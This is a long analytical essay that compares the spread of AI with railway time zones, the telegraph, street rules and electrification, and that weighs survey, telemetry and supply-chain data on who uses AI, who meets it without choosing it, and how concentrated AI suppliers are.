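Before 1883, most North American towns set their clocks by the sun, and railways ran on about fifty different times. On Sunday 18 November 1883, the railway companies of the United States and Canada replaced those railway times with a few time zones, an hour apart. William F. Allen, secretary of an association of railway managers, had drawn up the plan. No law required anyone else to adopt the new time, but a shopkeeper whose deliveries, post and customers all followed railway time had little reason to keep a different one.

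Railway time also affected people who never took a train. In Louisville, Kentucky, noon by the sun came about 17 minutes before noon by railway time. In 1902 a fire broke out there on the day an insurance policy was due to expire at noon. It was about 11:45 by railway time and a couple of minutes past twelve by the sun, so the parties went to court over which time applied to the policy. In 1889 the Supreme Court of Georgia had refused to let people in one line of business replace the sun as the legal measure of time. Detroit kept local time for most of two decades.

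The railway managers had steering power only as a group, because a single company that moved its clocks would have confused its own passengers. Their power lasted 35 years, until Congress wrote the zones into law in 1918 and let the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, set the boundaries. The commission largely kept the zones the railways had chosen, which shows that a standard can outlast the private power that created it. The change reached an enormous number of people but affected each of them only slightly. For most, it was a small nuisance followed by a lasting convenience.

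### Land far from the track

Railways affected farmers' wealth much more than their clocks. A farm is worth more if its owner can send crops cheaply to many buyers, and a new line hundreds of miles away can make that possible by completing a route. Economists call this market access. A simple version for county i adds up the population N of every other county j, and counts a county for less if it is expensive to reach:

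market access of i = Σ N_j / τ_ij^θ

The cost factor τ is 1.25 if goods worth $1 at the farm cost $1.25 delivered, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as costs rise. Suppose θ is 4 and a county's only market is a city of 100,000 people. At a cost factor of 1.25, the county's market access is about 41,000. If a distant railway lowers the factor to 1.10, market access rises to about 68,000, even though no track has been laid in the county.

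Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) estimate in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the total value of US farmland by 60%, and that extra canals or better country roads could have made up for little of the loss. They built a database of American railways and waterways to work out the cheapest freight route between counties, then compared changes in market access from 1870 to 1890 with changes in the value of farmland.

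Companies built railways where they expected growth, so land near a new line might have gained value anyway. To address this problem in their study of manufacturing, *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) controlled for construction in the county itself and relied on changes elsewhere in the network. They also used the fact that counties with good waterways had less to gain from railways. When a county's market access grew by one standard deviation more than another's, a fairly large difference, its productivity rose by 20% more between 1860 and 1880.

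Nobody can observe an 1890 without railways, so estimates of their effect on the whole country depend heavily on assumptions and are best read as a range. Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that doing without railways would have cost the economy 2.7% in 1890, mainly through higher transport costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add another 5.5%, because many firms were too small, for instance for lack of credit, and railways gave them a reason to expand. If fewer immigrants would have come to a country without railways, the estimated loss rises to 27%.

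Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that railway companies kept only 7% of the total return on the money invested in them. The rest went to others, including people who never used the railways. But railways could also undercut firms in river counties whose customers had previously had no alternative. Higher land values might mean higher rents for tenant farmers. And a rise in farmland values doesn't reflect the losses of the Native nations who had lived on much of that land.

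Most of the railways' effect on which distant counties prospered came from the network as a whole, because few companies choose such outcomes. Individual companies had influence through their freight charges. The only railway in a district could charge local farmers more for a short journey than it charged others for a longer one on a route with competition. Farmers' movements won state limits on charges in the 1870s, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required rates to be reasonable and public. The Act built on the old common-carrier rule that a carrier must serve everyone on fair terms. Courts soon weakened the Act, and the federal commission enforcing it could not set maximum rates effectively until 1906. Much of the remaining restraint on charges later came from lorries, which gave shippers another choice.

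### Who could use the street

In 1910, pedestrians could cross city streets wherever they liked, and children played in them. Cars made both dangerous, and motor accidents killed more than 200,000 Americans in the 1920s. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that the public at first blamed the drivers. In Cincinnati in 1923, some 42,000 people signed a petition to require a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

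The industry then worked to change the rules for pedestrians. Los Angeles adopted an ordinance in 1925 that confined them largely to crossings, and a model ordinance from a national conference soon helped spread similar rules. Motoring groups popularised "jaywalking", an insult for people who crossed in the wrong place. A national car makers' association offered newspapers free articles about accidents, and these tended to blame the pedestrian.

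Norton's evidence shows that these groups set out to change the rules and largely got what they wanted. It is harder to show that the rules would have been very different without them, because the number of drivers was growing quickly, drivers voted, and many city officials wanted traffic to move. No company could have changed the rules alone, so the steering power belonged to a coalition. That power has also lasted longer than the railways' control of timekeeping. Congress began to regulate the safety of cars themselves in 1966, which mainly protected the people inside them. California stopped most fines for harmless jaywalking only in 2023, nearly a century after the Los Angeles ordinance.

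Whoever first writes the rules for a shared space can burden non-users long after the technology becomes familiar. Pedestrians who refused to own a car still had to cross the road, so they had no practical way to avoid the rules made for it.

### The telegraph and the news

By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its main rivals and controlled most of the American telegraph. It formed an alliance with the Associated Press, a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news. Western Union gave the Associated Press favourable rates and stayed out of the news business. In return, member papers sent their dispatches over its wires and did not support rival telegraph companies. Members could also keep local competitors out of the association.

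In 1869 the journalist Henry George tried to organise a separate news service for the *San Francisco Herald*, which the association would not admit. Western Union changed its prices so that the *Herald* could not afford to continue. The paper's readers, most of whom had probably never sent a telegram, lost a source of news as a result. They could buy another paper, but it was likely to carry the same dispatches as the others.

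Critics also accused the alliance of political bias. William Henry Smith, who ran the association's western branch, was a friend of Rutherford Hayes, the Republican candidate in the disputed 1876 presidential election. Democrats alleged that Smith slanted the news and that Western Union let Republicans see Democratic telegrams. Historians still disagree about how much of this happened, and nobody can tell whether it changed the result.

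Of the four cases, the telegraph is the clearest example of influence by particular organisations. Two organisations had made an agreement, either could have changed its terms, and it affected readers who had no contract with Western Union. Railway time and jaywalking rules, by contrast, required action by a whole industry.

The alliance weakened in stages. A second national telegraph company grew up in the 1880s, and rival news agencies followed. After the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in 1900 that the Associated Press had to serve any newspaper, the association dissolved its Illinois company and reorganised in New York. Congress made telegraph companies common carriers under federal regulation in 1910. In 1945, almost eighty years after the alliance began, the US Supreme Court held that the association's rules for keeping out members' competitors broke antitrust law.

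### What the remedies did for non-users

Most of these remedies protected customers and helped other people only through those customers. A farmer could complain to the federal commission about a freight charge, but a reader whose newspaper couldn't get the wire service had to wait for a publisher or the government to sue.

Britain bought out its private telegraph companies in 1870. The Post Office ran the network as a public service and charged newspapers very low rates. The buyout ended the companies' control over the news, but the low rates contributed to years of losses, which taxpayers had to cover whether or not they sent telegrams.

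Regulating electricity prices could help customers, but not families who had no way to buy electricity. David and Wright credit part of the fall in American power prices after about 1914 to large regional networks under state regulation. The same political changes let utilities largely escape control by town governments. By the early 1930s a handful of holding companies, which own other companies, controlled most of the private industry. Utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered farms, and in 1935 only about one US farm in ten had power from the grid.

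Public loans brought electricity to most American farms. From 1935 a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent money to farmers' cooperatives, which built their own lines. Within twenty years about nine farms in ten had power. Congress also passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest electricity holding companies, but repealed it in 2005.

Regulation could also harm the public it was meant to protect. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission controlled entry into long-distance road haulage, and many economists came to believe that it was shielding established carriers from competition. Shoppers, most of whom didn't know the commission existed, paid for that protection through higher prices. In 1980 Congress removed much of the commission's control over road haulage and railways.

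### Diffusion and the power of states

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the wide spread of a general-purpose technology has historically mattered more to a country's rise than leading in invention and dominating the newest industries, which are the more common explanations. This spread takes decades, and it favours countries that train many ordinary engineers over those with only a few brilliant laboratories.

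Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States overtook other powers because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many more industries. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States on the strength of its electronics and memory chips. He argues that it didn't, partly because American firms used computers in more of the economy and had more software engineers to help them. He makes a similar argument about mechanisation in Britain during the first industrial revolution.

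Comin and Mestieri's results partly fit this argument. They find that differences in how long countries took to adopt new technologies explain much of the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them explain the gap that opened in the twentieth. But a country can be rich without being powerful, and their method can't show what a government could do with the extra income.

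The theory also rests on only three cases, all with known outcomes. The United States had a huge domestic market, abundant resources and little wartime damage at home, and any of these might explain its rise. It was also very good at inventing, which makes the effects of diffusion hard to separate from those of invention. Another objection is that a state with authority over one of Farrell and Newman's network hubs can put pressure on others even if its own firms are slow to use the technology. Ding could reply that such control rarely lasts without a strong economy to support it. That is plausible, but a decade of control would be long enough to harm many people abroad.

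Ding's theory is also about states, whose residents may not share the gains. In 1930 the United States was the world's largest industrial power, but most of its farms had no grid electricity. If governments accept his argument, they will probably push AI into offices, schools and public services as quickly as they can, which would bring it to many people who had not asked for it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

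Like earlier general-purpose technologies, AI has many uses and is still improving. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factories of 1900 that installed electric motors but kept their old layout and working methods. The early disputes over standards and rules will probably have counterparts too, such as disputes over the formats AI agents use to deal with shops and banks.

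The most obvious difference between AI and these earlier technologies is how quickly it can reach a country. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later arrived about 4.3 years sooner after their invention, on average. They noted that this lag cannot keep shrinking forever, and at six years for the internet it has little room left to shrink. AI software runs over existing networks, so it can arrive the day it is released, wherever its maker offers it and the government allows it. Differences in how intensively countries use AI are therefore more interesting to measure than arrival times, and the historical record gives less reason to expect those differences to close on their own.

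Early railways spread one line at a time, so farmers in one state could watch what happened in another and demand a law before the problem reached them. By contrast, an update to a search engine can change what hundreds of millions of people read within days. Data centres are more like railways because they take years to build, and nearby residents can learn about them before they open.

Such concentration has precedents. Western Union had a stronger hold on the American telegraph than any one company has on AI models, and many farmers had only one railway. However, those companies operated mostly within one country, where Congress or a court could eventually restrain them. A person in Kenya who is affected by an American AI company can't vote for the legislature with the most power over it. Even within the United States, remedies were slow. Congress needed 35 years to take over the time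 zones and 44 to regulate the telegraph. If an AI company's advantage lasts only two or three years, a remedy that slow would arrive long after the advantage had gone, though perhaps in time to deal with the standards it had left behind.

The record leans towards technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri kept 25 of the 104 technologies in their database, choosing those that had wide coverage in rich and poor countries and whose early spread was visible in the data. They assumed that these were representative. An invention that reached three countries and disappeared would not be in the average, so the 42-year lag is typical of successful technologies. Treating AI as the next electricity therefore assumes that it will succeed too. Comin and Hobijn add that missing data on older technologies in poor countries probably makes those countries' lags look too short.

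The case histories have a similar bias. Historians know a lot about Western Union because publishers complained in print and congressional committees took evidence. A river town that lost its trade to a railway had fewer ways to complain publicly and probably left fewer records. The famous remedies may also make redress look more common than it was, since a dispute that ended in the Supreme Court is much easier to find than one that nobody could afford to bring.

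## Surveys and usage data: how many people are non-users, and how many meet AI anyway

Comin and Mestieri could estimate how heavily a country used electricity or cars, but not how many of its people did without them. Researchers have tried to count AI users, and recent estimates range from under a fifth of people to two thirds, depending on the countries covered, the question asked and the method. Most people in the world are probably non-users, though even the lowest estimate implies about a billion users.

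### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimate of generative AI use. Its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period it covers. The estimate starts from telemetry, the anonymised activity records that software on people's devices sends back to the company.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use. The data come mainly from Windows desktops and tablets. Microsoft counts anyone who visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and its own Copilot, at least once. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month. It then scales the result up to the whole country, adjusting for how common computers are, how much internet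 use happens on phones, how many people share their data with Microsoft and how many are online. Countries with too little data get a regional average. Estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

Extrapolating from computer users to phone users matters most where few people own computers. Suppose 60% of a country's working-age people are online, a third of them on computers and the rest only on phones, and 30% of the computer users visit an AI tool. If the phone-only group is just as likely to use AI, 18% of the working-age population are users. If it is half as likely, the figure is 12%. Microsoft's formula is more elaborate, but it also relies on computer data to estimate AI use on most phones.

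Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption has risen steadily. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported a rise of 1.2 percentage points between the two halves of 2025. The company updated its figures in September 2026, putting adoption at 18.8% of the world's working-age population in the second quarter of that year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

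| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | not given | not given |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and it did grow from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. But the ratio stayed at about 1.8, meaning that people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South in each of the three periods. If that ratio holds, the gap in percentage points will keep growing until the North starts to run out of new users.

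About 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so if 18.8% use AI, there are roughly 1 billion users and 4.3 billion non-users in this age group. Microsoft's percentages for the world, North and South imply that about a fifth of the age group lives in the North. They also imply that some four in five working-age non-users live in the South, while the companies that build the leading models are mostly American or Chinese.

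### What surveys find

Surveys usually produce higher figures. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults about chatbots in February 2026, and 49% said they use them while 51% said they don't (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew's categories were "ever use" and "do not ever use", and someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could reasonably have chosen the second. Commentators nonetheless often describe the 51% as people who have never used a chatbot.

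Gallup surveyed people in 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, 2026), and 57% of them had never used AI, according to ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026). Gallup's interviewers first ask whether a person has heard of AI, and skip the questions about use if the person hasn't (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). If the 57% leaves out people who hadn't heard of AI, the true share of non-users is higher.

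The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveys people about their AI use in the past week. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of standalone systems such as ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that it had reached 51% by 2026.

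The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that 37% of individuals used generative AI in 2025 (Gibson, 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*). The share was 68% among people aged 16 to 24 but only 14% among those aged 55 to 74. Lack of internet access doesn't explain the gap, since 87% of the older group were online.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records to put the number of ChatGPT users at about 700 million a week in July 2025, or around 10% of the world's adults. The figure is more than a year old, but it can be used to check Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025. Microsoft's 15.1% is about 800 million people using any of 19 tools at some point in those six months. That should be far more than the number using one tool in one week. OpenAI's count includes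 some people with two accounts and some users over 64, but Microsoft's estimate still looks too low.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the difference comes from how the questions are worded. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had used generative AI at some point, and 34% had used it in the past week. Among Pew's respondents, 49% use chatbots but only 24% do so daily.

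A survey commissioned by Google found that 40% of Americans reported using chatbots going into 2026. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites two banks that looked at their own customers' spending.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Whom it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | Adults | 49% |
| Used a standalone AI system in the past week (Simon) | Adults in an online sample | 49% |
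| Reports using a chatbot (Google) | The public | 40% |
| Visited one of 19 tools, April to June 2026 (凤凰网) | People aged 15 to 64 | 33% |
| Uses a chatbot daily (Gottfried and colleagues) | Adults | 24% |
| Pays for an AI subscription (Illingworth) | Households that bank with PNC or Bank of America | 2% to 3% |

Pew's figure for any use and the Reuters Institute's figure for weekly use are both 49%, though weekly use should be lower. Use probably grew between the two surveys. The Reuters Institute also surveys people who sign up to answer questions online, and it warns that such samples miss people who are offline and overrepresent those who are educated and politically active. Its percentages are therefore likely to be too high for the population as a whole, but sampling is less likely to explain the year-to-year rise because the method stayed the same.

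The gap between Pew's and Microsoft's figures is larger than it looks, because Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who use AI least, and that should make its figure the higher one. Applying Pew's results by age to rough US population shares suggests that about 56% of adults under 65 use chatbots, compared with Microsoft's 33%. Some of these people probably use AI only on phones or inside another app. Microsoft's list includes Meta.ai, for example, but someone who asks Meta's assistant a question in WhatsApp may never visit that site. Survey respondents may also overstate their use.

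Web traffic offers a third method. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides the estimated number of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by each country's population. By this measure, average use across the countries in an international AI partnership rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Its estimate for Singapore is 63%, close to Microsoft's 64.3% for mid-2026. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the OECD team divides by the whole population, including children, but their closeness is some reassurance that telemetry isn't wildly wrong in a rich country where computers are common. Neither method has had a comparable test in a poor country where most people go online by phone.

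The companies also have a commercial interest in these figures. OpenAI can use a large number of weekly users to attract investors. Microsoft sells Copilot and cloud computing, and a ranking of countries by AI use may encourage governments near the bottom to buy more of both. Outsiders can read Microsoft's method but can't rerun it, because the telemetry is private. Gallup asked its AI questions in partnership with Microsoft, so its survey is not an entirely independent check. This doesn't mean that anyone altered the numbers, but a company with an interest in the result may choose a flattering definition, such as counting one visit in three months as use. However, Microsoft's estimate is lower than most survey figures, which is not what we would expect if the company had chosen its method to make AI look popular.

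### People who decline and people who can't

In *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried and colleagues put five possible reasons to the Americans who don't use them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how | 29% | 55% |
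| Others might judge them | 3% | 14% |

Most of these non-users seem to have made up their minds. About 67% say they are unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% say they are very likely to. The non-adopters whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed were more eager to learn, but there were only 23 of them. The two findings are partly compatible, because more than half of Pew's non-users say that not knowing how to use AI is at least a minor reason they don't. People may also lose interest in something they expect to find difficult.

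Pew's list omits cost, internet access and language. The omission is minor in the United States, where anyone with a connection can use a free version and the banks' figures suggest that most households don't have a paid one. Gibson reports that among older people in OECD countries, 43% saw no need for AI, 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% cited a lack of awareness.

Elsewhere these obstacles matter much more. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute attributes the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries to unequal access to the internet, basic digital skills and electricity, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. The World Bank and its partner agencies reported that about 666 million people had no access to electricity in 2023.

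Lack of internet access can explain at most about half of non-use among people aged 15 to 64. Even if all 2.2 billion people offline were in that age group, 2.1 billion of the 4.3 billion working-age non-users would still be online. The real number must be larger, since many people offline are children or elderly. Nobody has surveyed enough of these online non-users to say how many refuse AI and how many find that it runs badly on a cheap phone, uses up expensive data or works poorly in their language.

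Language seems to affect how many people use AI. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its estimate of the share of people using AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan. But the models were also improving in other ways, and Microsoft has no comparison with a country where only their handling of the language improved. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, specialised AI to local languages instead of building leading models of their own.

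The ways AI reaches non-users depend partly on why they don't use it. A family without electricity or internet sees no AI answers in search results and has no power bill that a data centre could raise. But the family may still pay more for a basic phone, and a government or aid agency can still use AI to decide what help they get. A retired man in Ohio who dislikes chatbots can be affected in all of these ways. Better internet access would give the family a choice about using AI, but the man would benefit more from an office that still answers the telephone.

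### Meeting AI without choosing it

Exposure to AI that people did not choose is easiest to measure in search engines, because people can see the AI answer at the top of the page. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents had seen an AI search answer in the past week, while 34% had used a standalone AI system. So at least 20% had seen an AI answer without using a standalone system that week. The true share was probably larger, since not everyone who used a standalone system will have seen an AI answer.

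The follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway. Simon, one of its authors, reports that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI answers in search in the past week. That is slightly above the 2025 figure, but differences in wording and countries could explain the increase. Because weekly use had climbed to 51%, the minimum share who meet AI in search without using it weekly fell from 20% to about 6%. Search engines showed AI answers to people who hadn't asked for them, and in these countries many of those people have probably since started using AI on purpose.

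Exposure in 2025 was 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK and 61% in the US, but only 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced its AI overviews. Google's decision about where to release the feature is the obvious explanation for most of the French gap, though other differences between the countries may have contributed. The decision is a good example of steering. If Google had also held the feature back in the UK, millions of people there who had never opened a chatbot would have seen a different search page.

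In the United States, where AI search summaries have been available for longer, reported exposure is still growing. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 59% of adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. The figure rises to 77% when it includes people who see them sometimes. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

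People who come across an AI search summary may not read it. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries. Scrolling past lets people partly avoid them, but does little when a summary fills the screen. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 28% of those who had seen AI answers said they rarely or never clicked through to the sources, which is one reason publishers are alarmed.

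### From a population to three groups

In Pew's February survey, 49% of American adults said they use chatbots. There are about 270 million adults in the country, so roughly 132 million use chatbots and 138 million don't.

Some of those 138 million also read AI summaries in search. The 60% of adults who read the summaries include many chatbot users, but the headline figures don't give the overlap. If all of the 49% who use chatbots read the summaries, 11% of adults (60 − 49) read them without using a chatbot. If chatbot users and non-users are equally likely to read them, the figure is 60% of the 51% who are non-users, or about 31% of adults.

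The answer probably lies between these, because young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to read AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) puts readership at 72% among people aged 18 to 29 and finds it lowest among those aged 65 and over. If 80% of chatbot users read the summaries, those readers make up 39% of all adults, and another 21% of adults meet AI only inside a search engine.

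| Group | Share of adults | Millions of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 49% | 132 | Survey answers |
| Don't use chatbots but read AI search summaries | 21% (range 11–31%) | 56 (30–83) | Survey answers and an assumed overlap |
| Do neither, as far as they know | 30% (range 20–40%) | 82 (55–108) | Whatever remains |

The size of the last group is the least certain. Up to 27 million of its members aren't sure whether they read AI summaries, according to Pew. The group would also shrink from 82 million to at most 46 million if seeing a summary counted as meeting AI. In Eddy's August figures, only 8% of adults never saw one or didn't use search engines, and another 9% weren't sure. Counting phone keyboards, customer-service lines and other products that contain AI would shrink the group further.

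AI can affect people in the last group only through what others do with it, for instance by raising their power bills or checking their benefit claims. Neither survey shows how many of them it has affected. People in the other two groups also pay power bills and claim benefits, so AI could be affecting close to all 270 million people through what others do with it.

A similar calculation for India or Nigeria would be mostly guesswork, because none of the nine countries the Reuters Institute surveyed is in Africa or South Asia. American reading habits are a poor guide to what people in Lagos see on their phones.

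### People who can't tell

Every exposure figure so far counts only the AI that people noticed. The retired woman in West Virginia could answer all of Pew's questions truthfully, and the results still wouldn't include the software that checked her food-assistance claim. If she also skips the search summaries, the calculation counts her among the people who do neither.

When Gallup tested its survey in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK, participants usually took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and the predictive systems that businesses use. Gallup therefore defined AI by common uses and named familiar tools. This makes answers from different countries easier to compare, but it does little to help respondents report systems they can't name. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 66% of people say they regularly use AI on purpose,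 yet about half feel they don't understand AI, or when and how it is used.

About a fifth of American adults told Pew that they have a smart doorbell that uses AI. The neighbours and delivery drivers these doorbells observe are non-users in that setting, and a survey of owners can't count them.

Another approach is to survey organisations instead of individuals. The OECD estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with at least 250. If a person dealt with ten such firms, picked at random, the chance that at least one used AI would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Most people deal with some large firms, so their chance would be higher. But a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft advertisements, so the calculation is almost no help in estimating how often AI affects a decision about a customer or job applicant.

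Counting decisions would be more useful than counting firms. A benefits office can find out how many claims its software checked last year, how many it flagged, and how many of the flagged claimants received a letter that mentioned the software. If the office published these numbers, researchers could begin to count the people household surveys miss.

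## Maps of the AI supply chain: who depends on whom

Researchers can trace who supplies whom, from the companies that make AI to the firms and offices that deal with the public, instead of surveying households. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) does this for several thousand organisations. Its map shows which suppliers have the most connections, but much less about how heavily other organisations depend on them.

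### Building the map

Cen and colleagues began with 36 developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. For each developer and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar deals. They found over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and listed the relationships it found, along with each one's type (such as supply, investment or partnership), direction and supporting passage.

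The raw list had 100,079 entries. Cen and colleagues removed individuals, relationships that had ended and pairs that were merely competitors. They also merged different names for the same company and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Two organisations can have many links, because each type of relationship counts once for every month in which a document describes it.

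They then checked 50 random entries by hand. They could not check four, for instance because the page no longer existed. Of the other 46, 45 were right in every respect they examined, and one listed an established relationship as a proposal. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could still be around 10%. The check covered names, types and status but not direction, which determines who counts as the supplier. It also couldn't reveal deals that the language model missed or that companies never announced.

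### The best-connected companies

An organisation's degree is the number of links it has. Google has the highest, at 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Degree includes links to investors and partners as well as customers, so Cen and colleagues also looked at supply links alone. They counted each supplier's descendants within two steps, meaning the organisations it supplies and the organisations those supply in turn. For example, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is a descendant of OpenAI because OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft and ByteDance gets them through Microsoft's cloud.

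| Company | Supply links | Descendants within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 852 |
| Nvidia | 275 | 1,017 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 924 |
| Amazon | 198 | 1,018 |
| Hugging Face | 140 | 942 |

Amazon has fewer than half as many supply links as Google but almost exactly as many descendants, because it supplies companies that have many customers of their own. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, overtakes OpenAI for the same reason. But the count doesn't reflect what each company sells, so a firm that sold Google a minor office tool would gain all of Google's customers as descendants.

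SpringRank estimates how far upstream an organisation is, meaning how close it is to the original suppliers. It treats each supply link as a spring that pulls the supplier towards a position one level above its customer. If A supplies B and B supplies C, their scores are 1, 0 and −1. Where companies supply each other, SpringRank chooses the scores that put the least total strain on the springs. TSMC, which manufactures chips, has the highest score at 1.60, and most of the other high scorers make chips or run data centres. Uber scores −0.65, and government buyers score lower still. The ranking does not include Uber's passengers.

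### How concentrated the network is

Cen and colleagues measured concentration in three main ways. The first is the share of ties that the best-connected tenth of companies hold. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and close to 1 if one company has them all. The third is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the ties. If four companies hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the ties, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by 0.52 gives 1.9, so the ties are about as concentrated as if two companies shared them equally. The Gini coefficient in this example is 0.45.

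| Ties between companies | Companies | Gini | Held by the top tenth | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |

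Computing and models are the most concentrated parts of the network on every measure. The companies in the network sell everything from chips to consulting, so they don't form a single market, and American antitrust guidelines don't apply to the network as a whole. Those guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl index is above 0.18, so an index of 0.054 would be very low for a market.

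Some of the concentration comes from the way Cen and colleagues searched. If each of the 36 developers had exactly 100 customers and no two developers shared a customer, the searches would find 100 ties for each developer but only one for each customer, because they would miss the customers' dealings with other firms. The developers would make up 1% of the companies and hold half of the ties. The Gini would be 0.49, even though the developers were all the same size. The reported Gini of 0.835 is well above that, so some of the concentration is probably real, but the figure is not a fair estimate for the whole industry.

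Cen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the share of ties held by the top tenth of companies have drifted upwards since the end of 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which means ties are spreading across more companies.

### Ties, dependence and chokepoints

The map doesn't show how much a customer needs a supplier's product or how easily the customer could switch suppliers, which are the two parts of dependence in Emerson's sense. A retailer trying out ten chatbots has ten times as many ties on the map as a clinic that keeps all its patient records with one software company.

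The number of ties also depends on how much journalists write about a company. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months of the data, presumably because articles keep mentioning the same investments. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, reported at anywhere from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion, counts as one link in February 2026, just as a small firm's would. Some entries are also out of date. In one, Microsoft has exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, and in another, OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud.

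The number of ties a company has also doesn't measure its market share, since a company with 20 huge customers can sell more than one with 500 small ones. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

A chokepoint is a supplier that many organisations depend on and cannot quickly replace. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group organisations that are connected to many of the same others, then counted each organisation's connections outside its group. Google has 574 of these outside connections, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. In computing, Nvidia has the most with 165, followed by AMD with 48.

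These counts measure how many organisations deal with a company, but not how long they would need to replace it. The Dutch firm ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it appears in none of the rankings because it has only a handful of customers for these machines and therefore few ties. Finding chokepoints like this requires asking customers how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

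### From a model developer to a holiday guest

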